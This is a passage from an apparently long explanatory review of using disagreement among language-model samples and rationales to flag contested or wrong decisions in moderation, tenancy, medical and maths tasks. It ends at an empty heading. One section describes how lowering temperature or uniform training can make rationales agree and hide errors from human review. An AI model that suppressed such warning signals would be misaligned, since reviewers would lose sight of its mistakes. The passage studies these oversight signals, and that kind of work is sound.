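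Their averages also combine decisions to keep a post with decisions to remove it. If annotators agree more about harmless posts, and agents give more varied reasons for keeping a post than for removing it, the same pattern would appear even if varied reasons and annotator disagreement were not directly linked. Separate averages for the two decisions would show whether this explains the pattern.

The four-to-one votes are less of a concern. A dissenting agent's rationale usually differs from the others, so most of these votes probably fell in the group with different reasons. They were presumably more contested than unanimous votes and so would have raised that group's average, but it was still the lowest of the four.

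#### How scatter could still rise with human disagreement

Across all 1,000 posts, the plain scatter of the rationales correlated positively with human disagreement (0.38), which seems to conflict with the table. The likely explanation is that scatter again partly measures split verdicts, which are themselves correlated with human disagreement. Scatter could then track human disagreement across all the posts but not among those where the sampled verdicts agree.

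The counts in the table don't show this directly. Reasons fell below the 0.72 cut-off in 83% of posts with agreed verdicts and 83% of posts with split verdicts. Posts below the cut-off were slightly less contested on average (0.64) than posts above it (0.76). The positive correlation must therefore come from differences in scatter among posts on the same side of the cut-off, which the four groups don't capture.

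Some invented similarity values illustrate how that could work. Suppose the average similarity is 0.68 when the verdicts agree and the reasons differ, 0.55 when both differ, and 0.75 in the two groups with similar reasons. Both 0.68 and 0.55 count as "different", but the reasons scatter more in the group with split verdicts. If every post matched its group's averages, the correlation between scatter and human disagreement would be about 0.37, even though the posts with scattered reasons and an agreed verdict would still have the least human disagreement.

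In these data, cases with a unanimous verdict but varied reasons belonged to the group that people found easiest to agree on. An agency that looked only at the positive correlation across all cases could easily conclude, wrongly, that it should review the refused tenancy application with five reasons.

### How the four combinations compared with simpler signals

Wawer and Chudziak then tested which signals could identify the most contested quarter of the posts. AUROC measures how well a signal ranks these posts above the others.

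| Signal | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence of one agent | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples from one agent | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Vote entropy of the five agents | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Plain scatter of the five rationales | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| The four combinations | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 labelled posts | 0.73 | 0.56 |

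Plain scatter did slightly better than vote entropy, but with about 250 contested posts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be chance. The F1 scores all look less impressive when compared with 0.40, the score for flagging every post. Stated confidence was the weakest signal by a small margin.

The four combinations had a clearer lead, but scattered reasons probably contributed little to it. If 250 posts are contested, a rule that flagged all 762 posts with split verdicts could reach an F1 of at most 2 × 250 / (762 + 250), or 0.49. A score of 0.59 requires flagging a smaller group, presumably the 127 posts with split verdicts and similar reasons. The rule would then flag posts where agents give similar reasons but still disagree, which is nearly the opposite of flagging scatter.

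Plain scatter worked poorly as an alarm in the earlier 600-post data. It caught 91.5% of the contested posts, which made up a third of the sample, but only 34.7% of the posts it flagged were contested. These figures imply that it flagged about 527 of the 600 posts, and picking that many at random would have caught about 88% of the contested ones. The four combinations caught fewer of the contested posts (84.5%), but 40.1% of the posts they flagged were contested.

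### What happened when all five prompts were the same

In one test, Wawer and Chudziak gave all five agents the same prompt and varied only the random seed, which resembles an agency repeating a single request.

| Agents | F1 of the four combinations | Difference from plain scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Five different concerns | 0.59 | +0.08 |
| Seven different concerns | 0.60 | +0.08 |
| Three different concerns | 0.55 | +0.06 |
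| Five concerns, without the harm-focused agent | 0.53 | +0.04 |
| Five identical prompts | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The advantage shrank when the team removed a concern, and disappeared when it removed the differences altogether. Wawer and Chudziak conclude that the gain depends on giving the agents different perspectives and that sampling several outputs is not enough. They didn't measure how much the scores vary between sets of runs, so the −0.01 is best read as no difference.

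The advantage appeared on more than one model. With different concerns, the four combinations beat plain scatter by 0.07 on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.09 on MiniMax M3. But those tests also used the five different prompts, so they don't show whether the advantage holds with a single prompt.

In the ablation with identical prompts, plain scatter remained a weak signal of human disagreement, with an F1 of about 0.51, the same as with different instructions. The average human disagreement in each of the four groups comes only from agents with different instructions, so unanimous verdicts with scattered reasons might not be the least contested cases when the prompts are identical. A model that answers the same prompt repeatedly has no assigned concern to draw on, so its reasons might scatter for other causes.

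### A contested case is not an error

All the moderation results concern posts on which people disagree, but an agency would usually rather know where its model has made a mistake. Suppose the rules require a "stable income" and the applicant is a freelancer whose earnings vary from month to month. Experienced staff might disagree about the application, so a refusal would be debatable but not plainly wrong. Now suppose the model refuses an applicant because it misreads a monthly income of £2,500 as £250. Anyone on the staff who read the file would approve that application. A signal could detect contested cases like the first and miss errors like the second, or the reverse.

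The two overlap in practice, as Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science papers. Thirteen models and the three researchers applied the same written rules to 100 texts per task. The researchers held out each of themselves in turn, so that no one person was the standard. They called a text clear if the other two agreed on it and ambiguous if they did not, then checked how often the models agreed with the person held out.

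In the seven tasks where people agreed most, the models agreed with the held-out person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven tasks, the figures were about 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people.

The 66% means that the models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of the ambiguous texts. The labels are yes or no, so when two people disagree about a text, the held-out third person must agree with one of them and is always in the majority. The models sided with the majority about as often as one of the three people picked at random would, because the three always split two to one on these texts.

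If a test of a warning signal took one person's label as the truth, it would count the models as wrong on roughly a third of the ambiguous texts. A signal that was good at finding contested cases would then appear to predict errors even if it never caught a real mistake, such as a misread income. It would also be wrong to dismiss every disagreement as ambiguity. Clear texts were so much more common that, by the study's counts, they still produced about two-thirds of the disagreements between models and people in the better seven tasks. In some of those cases, but not all, the held-out person also disagreed with both colleagues.

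Even specialists disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. For two of the tasks, Nakamura and colleagues asked specialists to label 20 texts each, half of them texts on which the models agreed most and half on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second. Many cases in one task had been contested because the instructions were vague. When the researchers rewrote those instructions, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

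#### Repeated runs of one model

Most of these comparisons are between different models. Nakamura and colleagues also ran each of seven open models ten times on every text, at a temperature of 1, and recorded how often the label changed at least once across the ten runs.

| Model | Label changed, people unanimous | Label changed, people divided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
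| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Only the first three models changed their labels significantly more often on the texts that divided people. For the other four, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Whether label disagreement reveals contested cases therefore depends on the model, and an agency would have to check the one it uses.

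Rationales could help most with models whose verdicts rarely change. Gemma 3 27B gave the same verdict all ten times on 98% of the texts that divided people, so counting votes would have made nearly all of them look settled. Its rationales might have varied more on those texts than on the clear ones, but the study compared only labels.

### When a unanimous answer is wrong

The five reasons for the tenancy refusal could all be true. Reasons that contradict one another are more troubling, since at most one of them can be right. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three agents recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat that is causing symptoms. Their recommendation is correct, even though they give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works and at least two of those accounts must be wrong.

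Wang and Yang measure how consistent the reasoning is among agents that give the same answer, separately from whether that answer is right. When the agents worked independently, an entailment model flagged a contradiction in 11% of the matched steps on one set of medical questions and 16% on another. On the second set, a round of ordinary debate lowered the average similarity of the reasoning from 0.80 to 0.77, but debate raised it from 0.84 to 0.91 when the prompt made agents tie each claim to a named medical fact and respond to one another's claims.

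Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, argue that scattered reasons are a sign of error. They reason that samples will cite the same mechanism when the model knows why an answer is right, but will each make up a justification when the answer is a shared mistake, because there is no true mechanism to cite. The atropine case is a counterexample to the first claim, since the agents agreed on a correct answer without citing the same mechanism. The second claim also has a gap, because a common misconception can supply a false mechanism that every sample repeats.

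Their test used far more cases than the four worked examples from Chaudhury and colleagues. The main model, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions from medical exams, with eight samples per question. On one set, all eight samples agreed straight away on 746 questions, but the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them. Vote entropy is zero for all 746, so it can't separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

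To compare the reasons, the researchers took only the concluding claim from each rationale, because the shared vocabulary of full rationales can hide a logical disagreement. An entailment model then estimated the probability eᵢⱼ that claim i implies claim j, and the score was

mean over all pairs of min(eᵢⱼ, eⱼᵢ)

Eight samples give 28 pairs. Each pair's score is the smaller of its two probabilities, so it is high only if each claim supports the other. The researchers call the average score rationale semantic entropy, but it measures support, so a higher value means more agreement. They did not use ordinary entropy because, on the most suspicious questions, grouping put all eight claims in separate groups. The entropy was then at its maximum of ln 8 for every one of those questions and could not rank them.

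They combined this score with a second check, which retrieved evidence against the shared answer and counted how many of the eight samples kept that answer. A system using both could answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 13.4% if it answered all of them. Of the full 746, it would answer about 413 with 37 errors and defer 333, of which 63 (about 19%) would be errors. Treated as a yes-or-no warning, deferral would have an AUROC of about 0.60, which is better than chance, but it would miss more than a third of the errors.

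It is uncertain how much of that comes from the rationales. The check with opposing evidence was informative by itself, since wrong unanimous answers changed in 14% to 27% of cases and correct ones in only 3% to 6%. The study's best-known figure, an AUROC of 0.696, doesn't measure how well scattered reasons reveal unanimous mistakes. It is for a different score, which combines 34 features of the whole process, and it includes questions on which the samples disagreed at first.

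The argument also fits medical exams better than many decisions about people. An exam question usually has one correct answer with one main explanation, so eight soundly reasoned samples can converge on that explanation. A sound decision to refuse someone may have several good reasons, so the samples' concluding claims could give one another little support even when the model has made no errors about the file.

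## What if the model is wrong in the same way every time?

Running a case again cannot expose a mistake that the model makes on every run. For example, the letting agency's model misread the applicant's monthly income of £2,500 as £250. If a crease in the scanned payslip hides a zero, the model may refuse the application five times and cite the low income each time. The verdicts and the reasons then both have an entropy of 0, so the refusal stands. A wrong verdict that the model repeats in all or nearly all samples is a *self-consistent error*.

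Comparing rationales could still reveal some of these errors, if the model reached the same wrong verdict for a different bad reason each time. There is little direct evidence on how often that happens, but much more on repeated wrong answers. That evidence suggests that repeated wrong answers make up a large share of all errors.

### How repeated errors defeat semantic entropy

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeated their wrong answers to trivia and science questions. When a model's answer at temperature 0 was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

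They then measured how well semantic entropy distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

A result below chance follows from how the AUROC handles ties. If semantic entropy simply counts samples, every self-consistent error scores 0. It ties with each correct answer that the model also repeats every time, and it ranks below any correct answer that varies. If a share u of the correct answers never vary, then

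AUROC = u/2

With u at 92%, this gives 0.46, and it can never exceed 0.5. Two of the eight published figures are slightly above 0.5, so the scores behind them can't have come from a plain count of the same samples.

The AUROC over all errors is an average of the AUROCs for inconsistent and self-consistent errors, weighted by how common each kind is. Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Suppose a small model makes 60 inconsistent errors and 40 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 10 and 40. If the AUROC stays at 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, the overall figure falls from 0.71 to 0.54, so disagreement is almost no help in finding the larger model's errors, even though it makes half as many.

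Other signals did better at detecting self-consistent errors. When the researchers asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true" as a confidence score, the AUROC on these errors was between 0.53 and 0.75. Using a second model also helped. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

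That low overlap comes from factual questions, and models may share more errors when they judge quality. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models compare pairs of responses on points such as relevance and truthfulness. When one of the five best models disagreed with the human label, another did so 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict, which differed from the human label. Some of these are probably contested cases rather than errors, because each label came from one annotator and in most of these cases the models picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie.

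### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi isolated the effect of this step with Qwen3, which lets the user switch reasoning on or off. Both modes use the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so a difference between them can't come from different training.

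The study used 1,171 problems from five benchmarks and drew eight samples per problem from each of eight model set-ups, for a total of 74,944 samples. Four were Qwen3 set-ups at two sizes, 8B and 32B, each with reasoning on and off. The other four were models from different families, included as a wider check.

Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide with a *collision index*. If n samples for a problem are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

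C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

This is the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random, give the same answer.

Suppose a model assigns a billing code to a hospital visit eight times and is right three times. If the five wrong codes are B, B, C, D and E, the index (the share of pairs of wrong answers that match) is (2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.1, and the right code wins the vote with three samples. If they are B, B, B, B and C, the index is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and code B wins by four to three. The model is right equally often in both cases, but in this example the right code wins only when the errors are spread out.

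The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open-ended) | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME (open-ended) | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC (open-ended) | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.590 |

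A model gets fewer problems wrong when it reasons, and the ones it still gets wrong may be those with one tempting wrong answer, which could explain the higher index. Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes produced at least two errors. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that could be made, as one benchmark had too few such problems for the 32B model. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since only six of the ten original differences had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, and all ten come from one family of models.

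When the only choices are to refuse or approve, the index is always 1, because there is only one wrong verdict. The finding therefore matters most for decisions with many possible labels, such as billing codes. It could also matter for rationales if reasoning makes the model repeat the same flawed argument, but the study compared only answers.

#### Fewer errors for the vote to fix

Reasoning also left far fewer problems on which concentrated errors could decide the vote, which roughly offset this effect. When at least half the samples are right, the right answer nearly always wins, however the errors are spread. Althoubi found that fewer than half the usable samples were right on an average of 13.6% of problems with reasoning on and 36.9% with it off.

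It is less clear how much harm the concentration did on those problems. When some but fewer than half of the samples were right, voting recovered the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The rate was lower for the reasoning models, as expected, but the difference could be due to chance.

#### Can confidence correct the vote?

When one wrong answer dominates the samples, giving more weight to those in which the model seems more confident may not correct it. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing this on the eight set-ups and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so weighting could have improved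 few answers.

These tests concern choosing a better answer, which is harder than noticing a doubtful one. Agreement among the samples still ranked right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.96 for Qwen3, though it did slightly less well with reasoning turned on in each of four comparisons. An agency that only needs to choose cases for review could therefore still use agreement, even where no weighting would improve the verdict.

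Another signal, the probability the model gave to its final answer, changed direction between the two modes. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined it with five other signals. For the 8B model, a high probability counted as evidence that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but as evidence that it was wrong when reasoning was on. An agency that switches reasoning on would need to retest its warning signals, even if nothing else about the model changes.

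### When every sample sees the same misleading input

Repeating a request also repeats anything misleading in it, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Althoubi describes an experiment by Kaihua Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Part of the agreement had apparently come from a bias toward certain positions in the list. The figures come from runs by students on a graduate course, who did not record the exact model versions.

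Wrong documents can also lead a model to give the same wrong answer every time. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) studied systems that look up documents and pass them to a model along with the question. In one example, the question was which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the system looked up material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and all five sampled answers were "Ramesses II".

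The answer depends on the documents as well as on the model:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(answer | question, documents) × p(documents | question)

The sum runs over every set of documents that the search might return. If the search nearly always returns the same set, one term dominates. More samples will show how much the model's reading of those documents varies, but not whether they were the right documents.

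Julka compared two retrieval methods. Dense retrieval finds passages whose embeddings resemble the question's. Graph retrieval follows links in a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them, and falls back on dense retrieval when the links are weak. GPT-4o-mini answered each question five times at a temperature of 1. The samples showed no disagreement for 59% of the wrong answers under dense retrieval and 42% under graph retrieval. A signal that relies on disagreement could therefore catch at most 41% of the errors under dense retrieval and 58% under graph retrieval.

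The share of errors on which the samples were unanimous varied widely between sets of questions. It was highest on the one set with fixed answers (yes, no or maybe), which most resembles a set of verdicts. The share there was 84% of 25 errors under dense retrieval and 67% of 27 errors under graph retrieval. It was below 10% on a set of clinical questions with free-text answers, but each method made only about a dozen errors on that set.

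Drawing more samples helped a little. On one set of questions, 79% of the errors under dense retrieval showed no disagreement across five samples, and 68% still showed none across 20.

Retrieval did not cause all of these errors. Some questions were ambiguous, and the model may sometimes have been confidently wrong despite having suitable documents. Julka therefore treats the rates as upper bounds on the share of errors caused by faulty retrieval.

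Two further checks tested whether the retrieved passages contradicted the answer and whether the graph linked the answer to the question. Under graph retrieval, at least one of them flagged 134 of the 141 unanimous errors (95%), but they also flagged most correct answers. When Julka accepted only answers that passed both checks and were in the more consistent half of their set, 7.7% of all answers qualified. So about 85% of the answers in the more consistent half must have failed a check, which makes the 95% rate much less impressive.

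### Do the reasons still scatter when the verdict is always wrong?

Comparing rationales may reveal some consistent errors but not others, depending on their source. If the model misreads the payslip, each rationale will probably cite the income, and comparing them won't help. But if the model has learned to refuse applicants from one part of town and never cites the address, it might cite the credit record on one run and the missing letter on the next. That disagreement could expose the error, although an application with several real faults would look the same.

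In mathematics, samples with the same wrong answer tend to share a mistake. In *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 32 solutions to each of a set of competition problems. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether pairs of wrong solutions contained the same basic error. In 94% of 127 problems, pairs with the same wrong answer shared an error more often than pairs with different wrong answers.

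One problem asked for the sum of all the radii at which a circle touches a curve. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. Nine samples answered 9 because they kept only the smaller radius, and four answered 41 because they kept only the larger. Six answered 0 because they found one radius, allowed it to be negative as well as positive, and added the two values. Some of those six started from 9 and others from 41, so their steps differed slightly even though they made the same basic error and reached the same answer.

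The 94% doesn't settle the main question. It is a comparison between two rates and doesn't show how often samples with the same wrong answer had different errors. Liu and colleagues also included only problems with at least two different wrong answers, which excludes every problem on which the model always gave the same wrong answer.

Embeddings are a poor way to fill this gap because they can place contradictory claims close together. Liu and colleagues found that 76% of 403 pairs of solutions with different final answers had a cosine similarity above 0.95, so a low scatter score on a self-consistent error would be weak evidence that the reasons agreed.

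*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* showed that different misconceptions can lead pupils to the same wrong answer. Models may make a narrower range of mistakes than people do. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared errors in 224 exam answers from high-school students with errors in 224 solutions by models instructed to write like students. It computed an embedding for each passage that contained an error and measured its average distance from the most similar ones, which was 0.114 for the models and 0.176 for the students. The models' errors also formed tighter and more clearly separated groups, with a silhouette score (a measure of that separation) of 0.518, compared with 0.334 for the students' errors.

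The models still made many different errors, though each closely resembled some others. The statistical model that best fitted their errors had 27 groups, compared with 6 for the students' errors. Uniform writing may have made the models' errors look more alike than they were. The study covered only 14 problems and mixed solutions from many models, so it doesn't show how much one model's errors vary from run to run. A single model's errors would probably vary less than the mixture's.

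#### A wrong verdict with a supporting rationale

A rationale could also expose an error by arguing for the other verdict, but this seems to be rare. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the responses being judged, and asked which response each rationale favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the readers identified that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from only 2%. An automatic check on a much larger set found that 65.8% of the rationales for wrong verdicts supported the verdict, but it missed some support that the human readers recognised.

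The rationales for wrong verdicts covered less of the human annotators' reasoning than those for correct verdicts, scoring 21 to 23 out of 100 compared with 36 to 39. A system in use couldn't compute this score because it has no human rationale to compare with. The benchmark also has only one rationale per judge in each condition, so it can't show whether a judge would have given a different rationale for the same wrong verdict on another run.

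#### The missing measurement

The direct test would compare how much one model's reasons vary on cases it gets wrong on every run with how much they vary on cases it gets right on every run. The collision index could measure this variation, with reasons in place of wrong answers. Ten refusals that split 4/3/3 among three reasons have an index of (12 + 6 + 6)/90, or 0.27, while ten that all cite the misread income have an index of 1. If the index were usually lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones, scattered reasons would be a useful warning even when every run reaches the same verdict.

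The medical-exam study by Wang, Wang and Yang comes closest, but its main result for unanimous answers doesn't isolate the reasons. Having the model rank its own solutions is another possible remedy, but so far there are only a few worked examples. No one has yet made the comparison for decisions about people.

### Losing the signal and keeping the errors

An operator can make the reasons agree without improving the verdicts. The simplest way is to lower the temperature, if the model has that setting. In the earlier example, the model chose "income", "address" or "references" as the main problem, with a 67% chance of "income" at a temperature of 1. The chance that five runs all cite income is then 13%. For the same application and the same trained model, it rises to 49% at a temperature of 0.5 and 97% at 0.2.

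Lowering the temperature can turn inconsistent errors into consistent ones. Suppose each run has a 70% chance of reaching the wrong verdict on each of 100 cases. With five independent runs per case, the majority is wrong on about 84 cases. The runs are unanimous on only about 17 of those, so a split vote gives some warning on the other 67. If a lower temperature makes the model always choose its likelier verdict, it gets all 100 cases wrong with no disagreement. Cases with a 30% chance of error would all be decided correctly, so overall accuracy could stay the same or even rise while disagreement no longer revealed the remaining errors.

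Training can also make a model's wrong answers less varied. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct final answers. In each batch, they counted the problems on which its wrong answers were not all the same. The number fell from 182 to as few as 54. Part of this fall could reflect better accuracy, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to make different ones.

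The loss was avoidable. A second version of the training penalised common wrong answers more heavily than rare ones. The count never fell below 112 and ended at 146, and average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 54.1%, compared with 47.8% for the ordinary version. So a model can become more accurate and still vary its mistakes. These figures describe final answers, and nobody appears to have tested directly how training that rewards uniform explanations affects disagreement among rationales.

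Suppose the agency trains its model on refusal letters that always put income first, because applicants find them easier to follow. The model may then cite income in nearly every refusal, even those it would once have explained in five different ways. If the agency sends staff only the cases where the rationales disagree, the number sent for review might fall from 200 to 50 while the model still makes 100 errors. To find out whether errors had also fallen, the agency would have to check a random sample of the decisions staff no longer review.

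## Is one rationale enough to predict an error?

One rationale can help predict an error, and generating one takes about a fifth as much text as generating five. But the best result so far needed thousands of decisions that people had already checked. An agency without those would probably do better to run each case twice and ask for the model's confidence both times.

### Reading the words of a rationale

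Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, had four models label what teachers said in 63 mathematics lessons. The six labels were teaching techniques, such as restating a student's words or pressing for reasoning. The models added a short rationale whenever they assigned a technique, which gave 30,300 labels with rationales. Trained educators had already labelled the lessons, so the researchers knew which labels were right. Their method had three steps:

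1. A program turns each rationale into a list of word weights. A word gets more weight if it is frequent in that rationale and rare in the others.
2. The researchers train a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote, on 24,190 of the rationales, each marked as belonging to a right or a wrong label.
3. The forest predicts from the words alone whether the other 6,110 labels are right.

The forest was correct 81.1% of the time and had an F1 of 0.83 for recognising right labels. The published figures imply that about 54% of the labels were right, so a rule that accepted every label would have had an F1 of about 0.70. They also imply that the forest flagged 76% of the wrong labels and 15% of the right ones, which gives it an AUROC of about 0.81 as a yes-or-no warning.

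If those rates held for the letting agency's 1,000 applications, 100 of which were decided wrongly, the forest would flag about 210 applications and catch 76 of the errors. Picking 210 at random would catch about 21. But the agency would first need a large set of checked decisions to train the forest.

The study compares the forest only with four other classifiers trained on the same words, not with stated confidence, repeated sampling, or a rule based only on the label. The label-only comparison matters because a rationale usually reveals its label. Suppose a model uses two labels equally often, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 20%. Accepting every use of the first and rejecting every use of the second gives an F1 of 0.86 without reading any rationales. Some of the forest's success may have come from this shortcut. For the technique of getting students to relate to one another's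 ideas, the forest's F1 was only 0.15, and a separate forest trained on that label alone raised it to 0.46.

The models also gave no rationale when they found no technique, so the forest could not detect techniques they had missed. An agency whose model explained only its refusals could use this method to look for wrongful refusals, but not wrongful approvals.

#### Hedges and causal words

Hedges such as "might" and "could" were about five times as common in the rationales for wrong labels, and words such as "think" and "realize" were about twice as common. Causal words such as "because" were more common in the rationales for right labels, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12. Even at the higher rate, only about one in 25 rationales of 22 words would contain a causal word, so the absence of one is almost no evidence that a particular label is wrong.

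Word counts also ignore what a hedge refers to. One of the study's examples of a hedged, mistaken rationale describes a teacher explaining that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The "might" refers to the measurement, not the label, and the same sentence contains a causal word, "because". *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026), which tried counting such words to choose training problems, notes that "x is positive but less than 1" contains "but" without any change of mind.

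Still, the link between hedging and error also appears outside classrooms. *AbductionBench* (2026) found more uncertainty and backtracking around the middle of incorrect chains of reasoning, pooled over eight models. In the classroom study, wrong rationales were also longer than right ones for most techniques. But in the longer reasoning traces that *U-Space* (2026) examined, the lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped too much to tell from length whether a given answer was wrong.

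The words tied to particular labels are more informative. For the restating label, "verbatim" and "repeats" were associated with correct labels, and "clarify" and "rephrase" with wrong ones. Restating means repeating what the student said, so a rationale that describes rephrasing conflicts with its own label. Yoo and colleagues look for a similar mismatch by comparing each patent rationale with the definition of its code, which doesn't require checked examples.

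Errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harder to detect (F1 of 0.75) than those by GPT-5 and o3 (above 0.85). Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that as models write more fluently, their wrong rationales read more like their right ones. But F1 also depends on how many of a model's labels are right, so these scores don't isolate how well a rationale predicts errors.

#### Could the forest have seen the test cases before?

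All four models labelled the same lessons, so a careless split could have put one model's rationale for a remark in the training set and another's in the test set, and the forest might have recognised the remark. The preprint describes only a random split, but the published version adds that each transcript stayed entirely in one set. The set sizes support this. They differ slightly from the 24,240 and 6,060 rationales that a plain 80–20 split would have given, and keeping transcripts whole would explain the difference. The same remark therefore probably didn't appear in both sets.

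### Watching the answer settle

A method that needs no checked decisions to train on follows the model's likely answer through one chain of reasoning. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes one solution, and a program splits it into steps.
2. After each step, the model completes the solution five times from that point, and the program computes the entropy of the five answers.
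3. The solution passes if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

Entropies of 0.95, 0.67 and 0 pass, for example, while 0.67, 0.95 and 0 fail, even though both sequences end in complete agreement.

Zhao tested this on 300 school mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model got 63.0% of all the problems right, and 68.8% of the 221 that passed. Of the 79 that failed, it got 42 wrong, compared with about 29 expected in a random 79. The total drop in entropy was not significantly related to correctness.

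The size of the effect is uncertain. Accuracy was 21.9 points higher for solutions that passed than for those that failed, but three more runs with different random seeds gave gaps of only 5 to 14 points. On 500 harder problems the gap was 33.3 points, but only 27% of the solutions passed.

The method also isn't as cheap as "one chain" suggests, since it needs about 25 short completions per problem. Zhao estimates the total at about 1,500 tokens. On the same 300 problems, simply sampling several full solutions cost less:

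| Signal | Tokens per problem | Accuracy on all problems | Accuracy at 73.7% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one solution (shorter is better) | 235 | 63.0% | 65.6% |
| Model says yes or no to its own answer | 237 | 63.0% | 63.3% |
| Model scores its own answer | 242 | 63.0% | 62.4% |
| Entropy never rises | About 1,500 | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| Agreement among three full solutions | 831 | 66.0% | 70.6% |
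| Agreement among five full solutions | 1,386 | 65.3% | 69.7% |

Sampling three full solutions beat the entropy method by only four problems out of 221, which could easily be chance. Part of that lead also comes from majority voting, which corrects some mistakes before any problem is set aside. But the entropy method used nearly twice as much computation, so it was no more efficient than repeated sampling on these problems. Asking the model to judge its own answer took very little computation but was almost useless for predicting errors. Measuring a solution's length took no extra computation, and averaged over all levels of coverage, length ranked the solutions about as well as the entropy method did.

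### Quoting the evidence before giving a confidence score

Asking a model to quote the text that supports its answer can make its stated confidence more accurate. *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) tested this on 3,000 tweets about ten disasters. Four models sorted the tweets into five categories, such as damage to infrastructure or offers of help. The models quoted the relevant words either before or after choosing a category, and gave the probability that the choice was right.

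The researchers measured the result with *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of cases with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. A model that reports 95% confidence on every tweet and classifies about 88% of them correctly has an ECE of 0.07. Quoting first lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.036 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.075 to 0.065 for Llama 3.1 8B.

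The content of the quotation mattered. When the researchers asked for the confidence score in a separate request, GPT-4o mini had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069 without a quotation and 0.035 with one. Replacing the quoted words with random phrases raised the ECE to 0.074.

These results measure calibration, and the study gives no AUROC for any of the models, so they don't show whether the confidence scores separate wrong answers from right ones any better. Higher accuracy can also lower an overconfident model's ECE without improving its confidence scores. That could explain Mistral 7B's result, since its accuracy rose by nearly seven points when it quoted evidence and its ECE fell by about five. It doesn't fit GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy rose by only 0.4 points when it quoted first.

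Some reasons for a decision are also easier to support with a quotation than others. A model can quote the income on a payslip, but it has nothing to quote when its reason is that the employer's letter is missing.

### One sample or several

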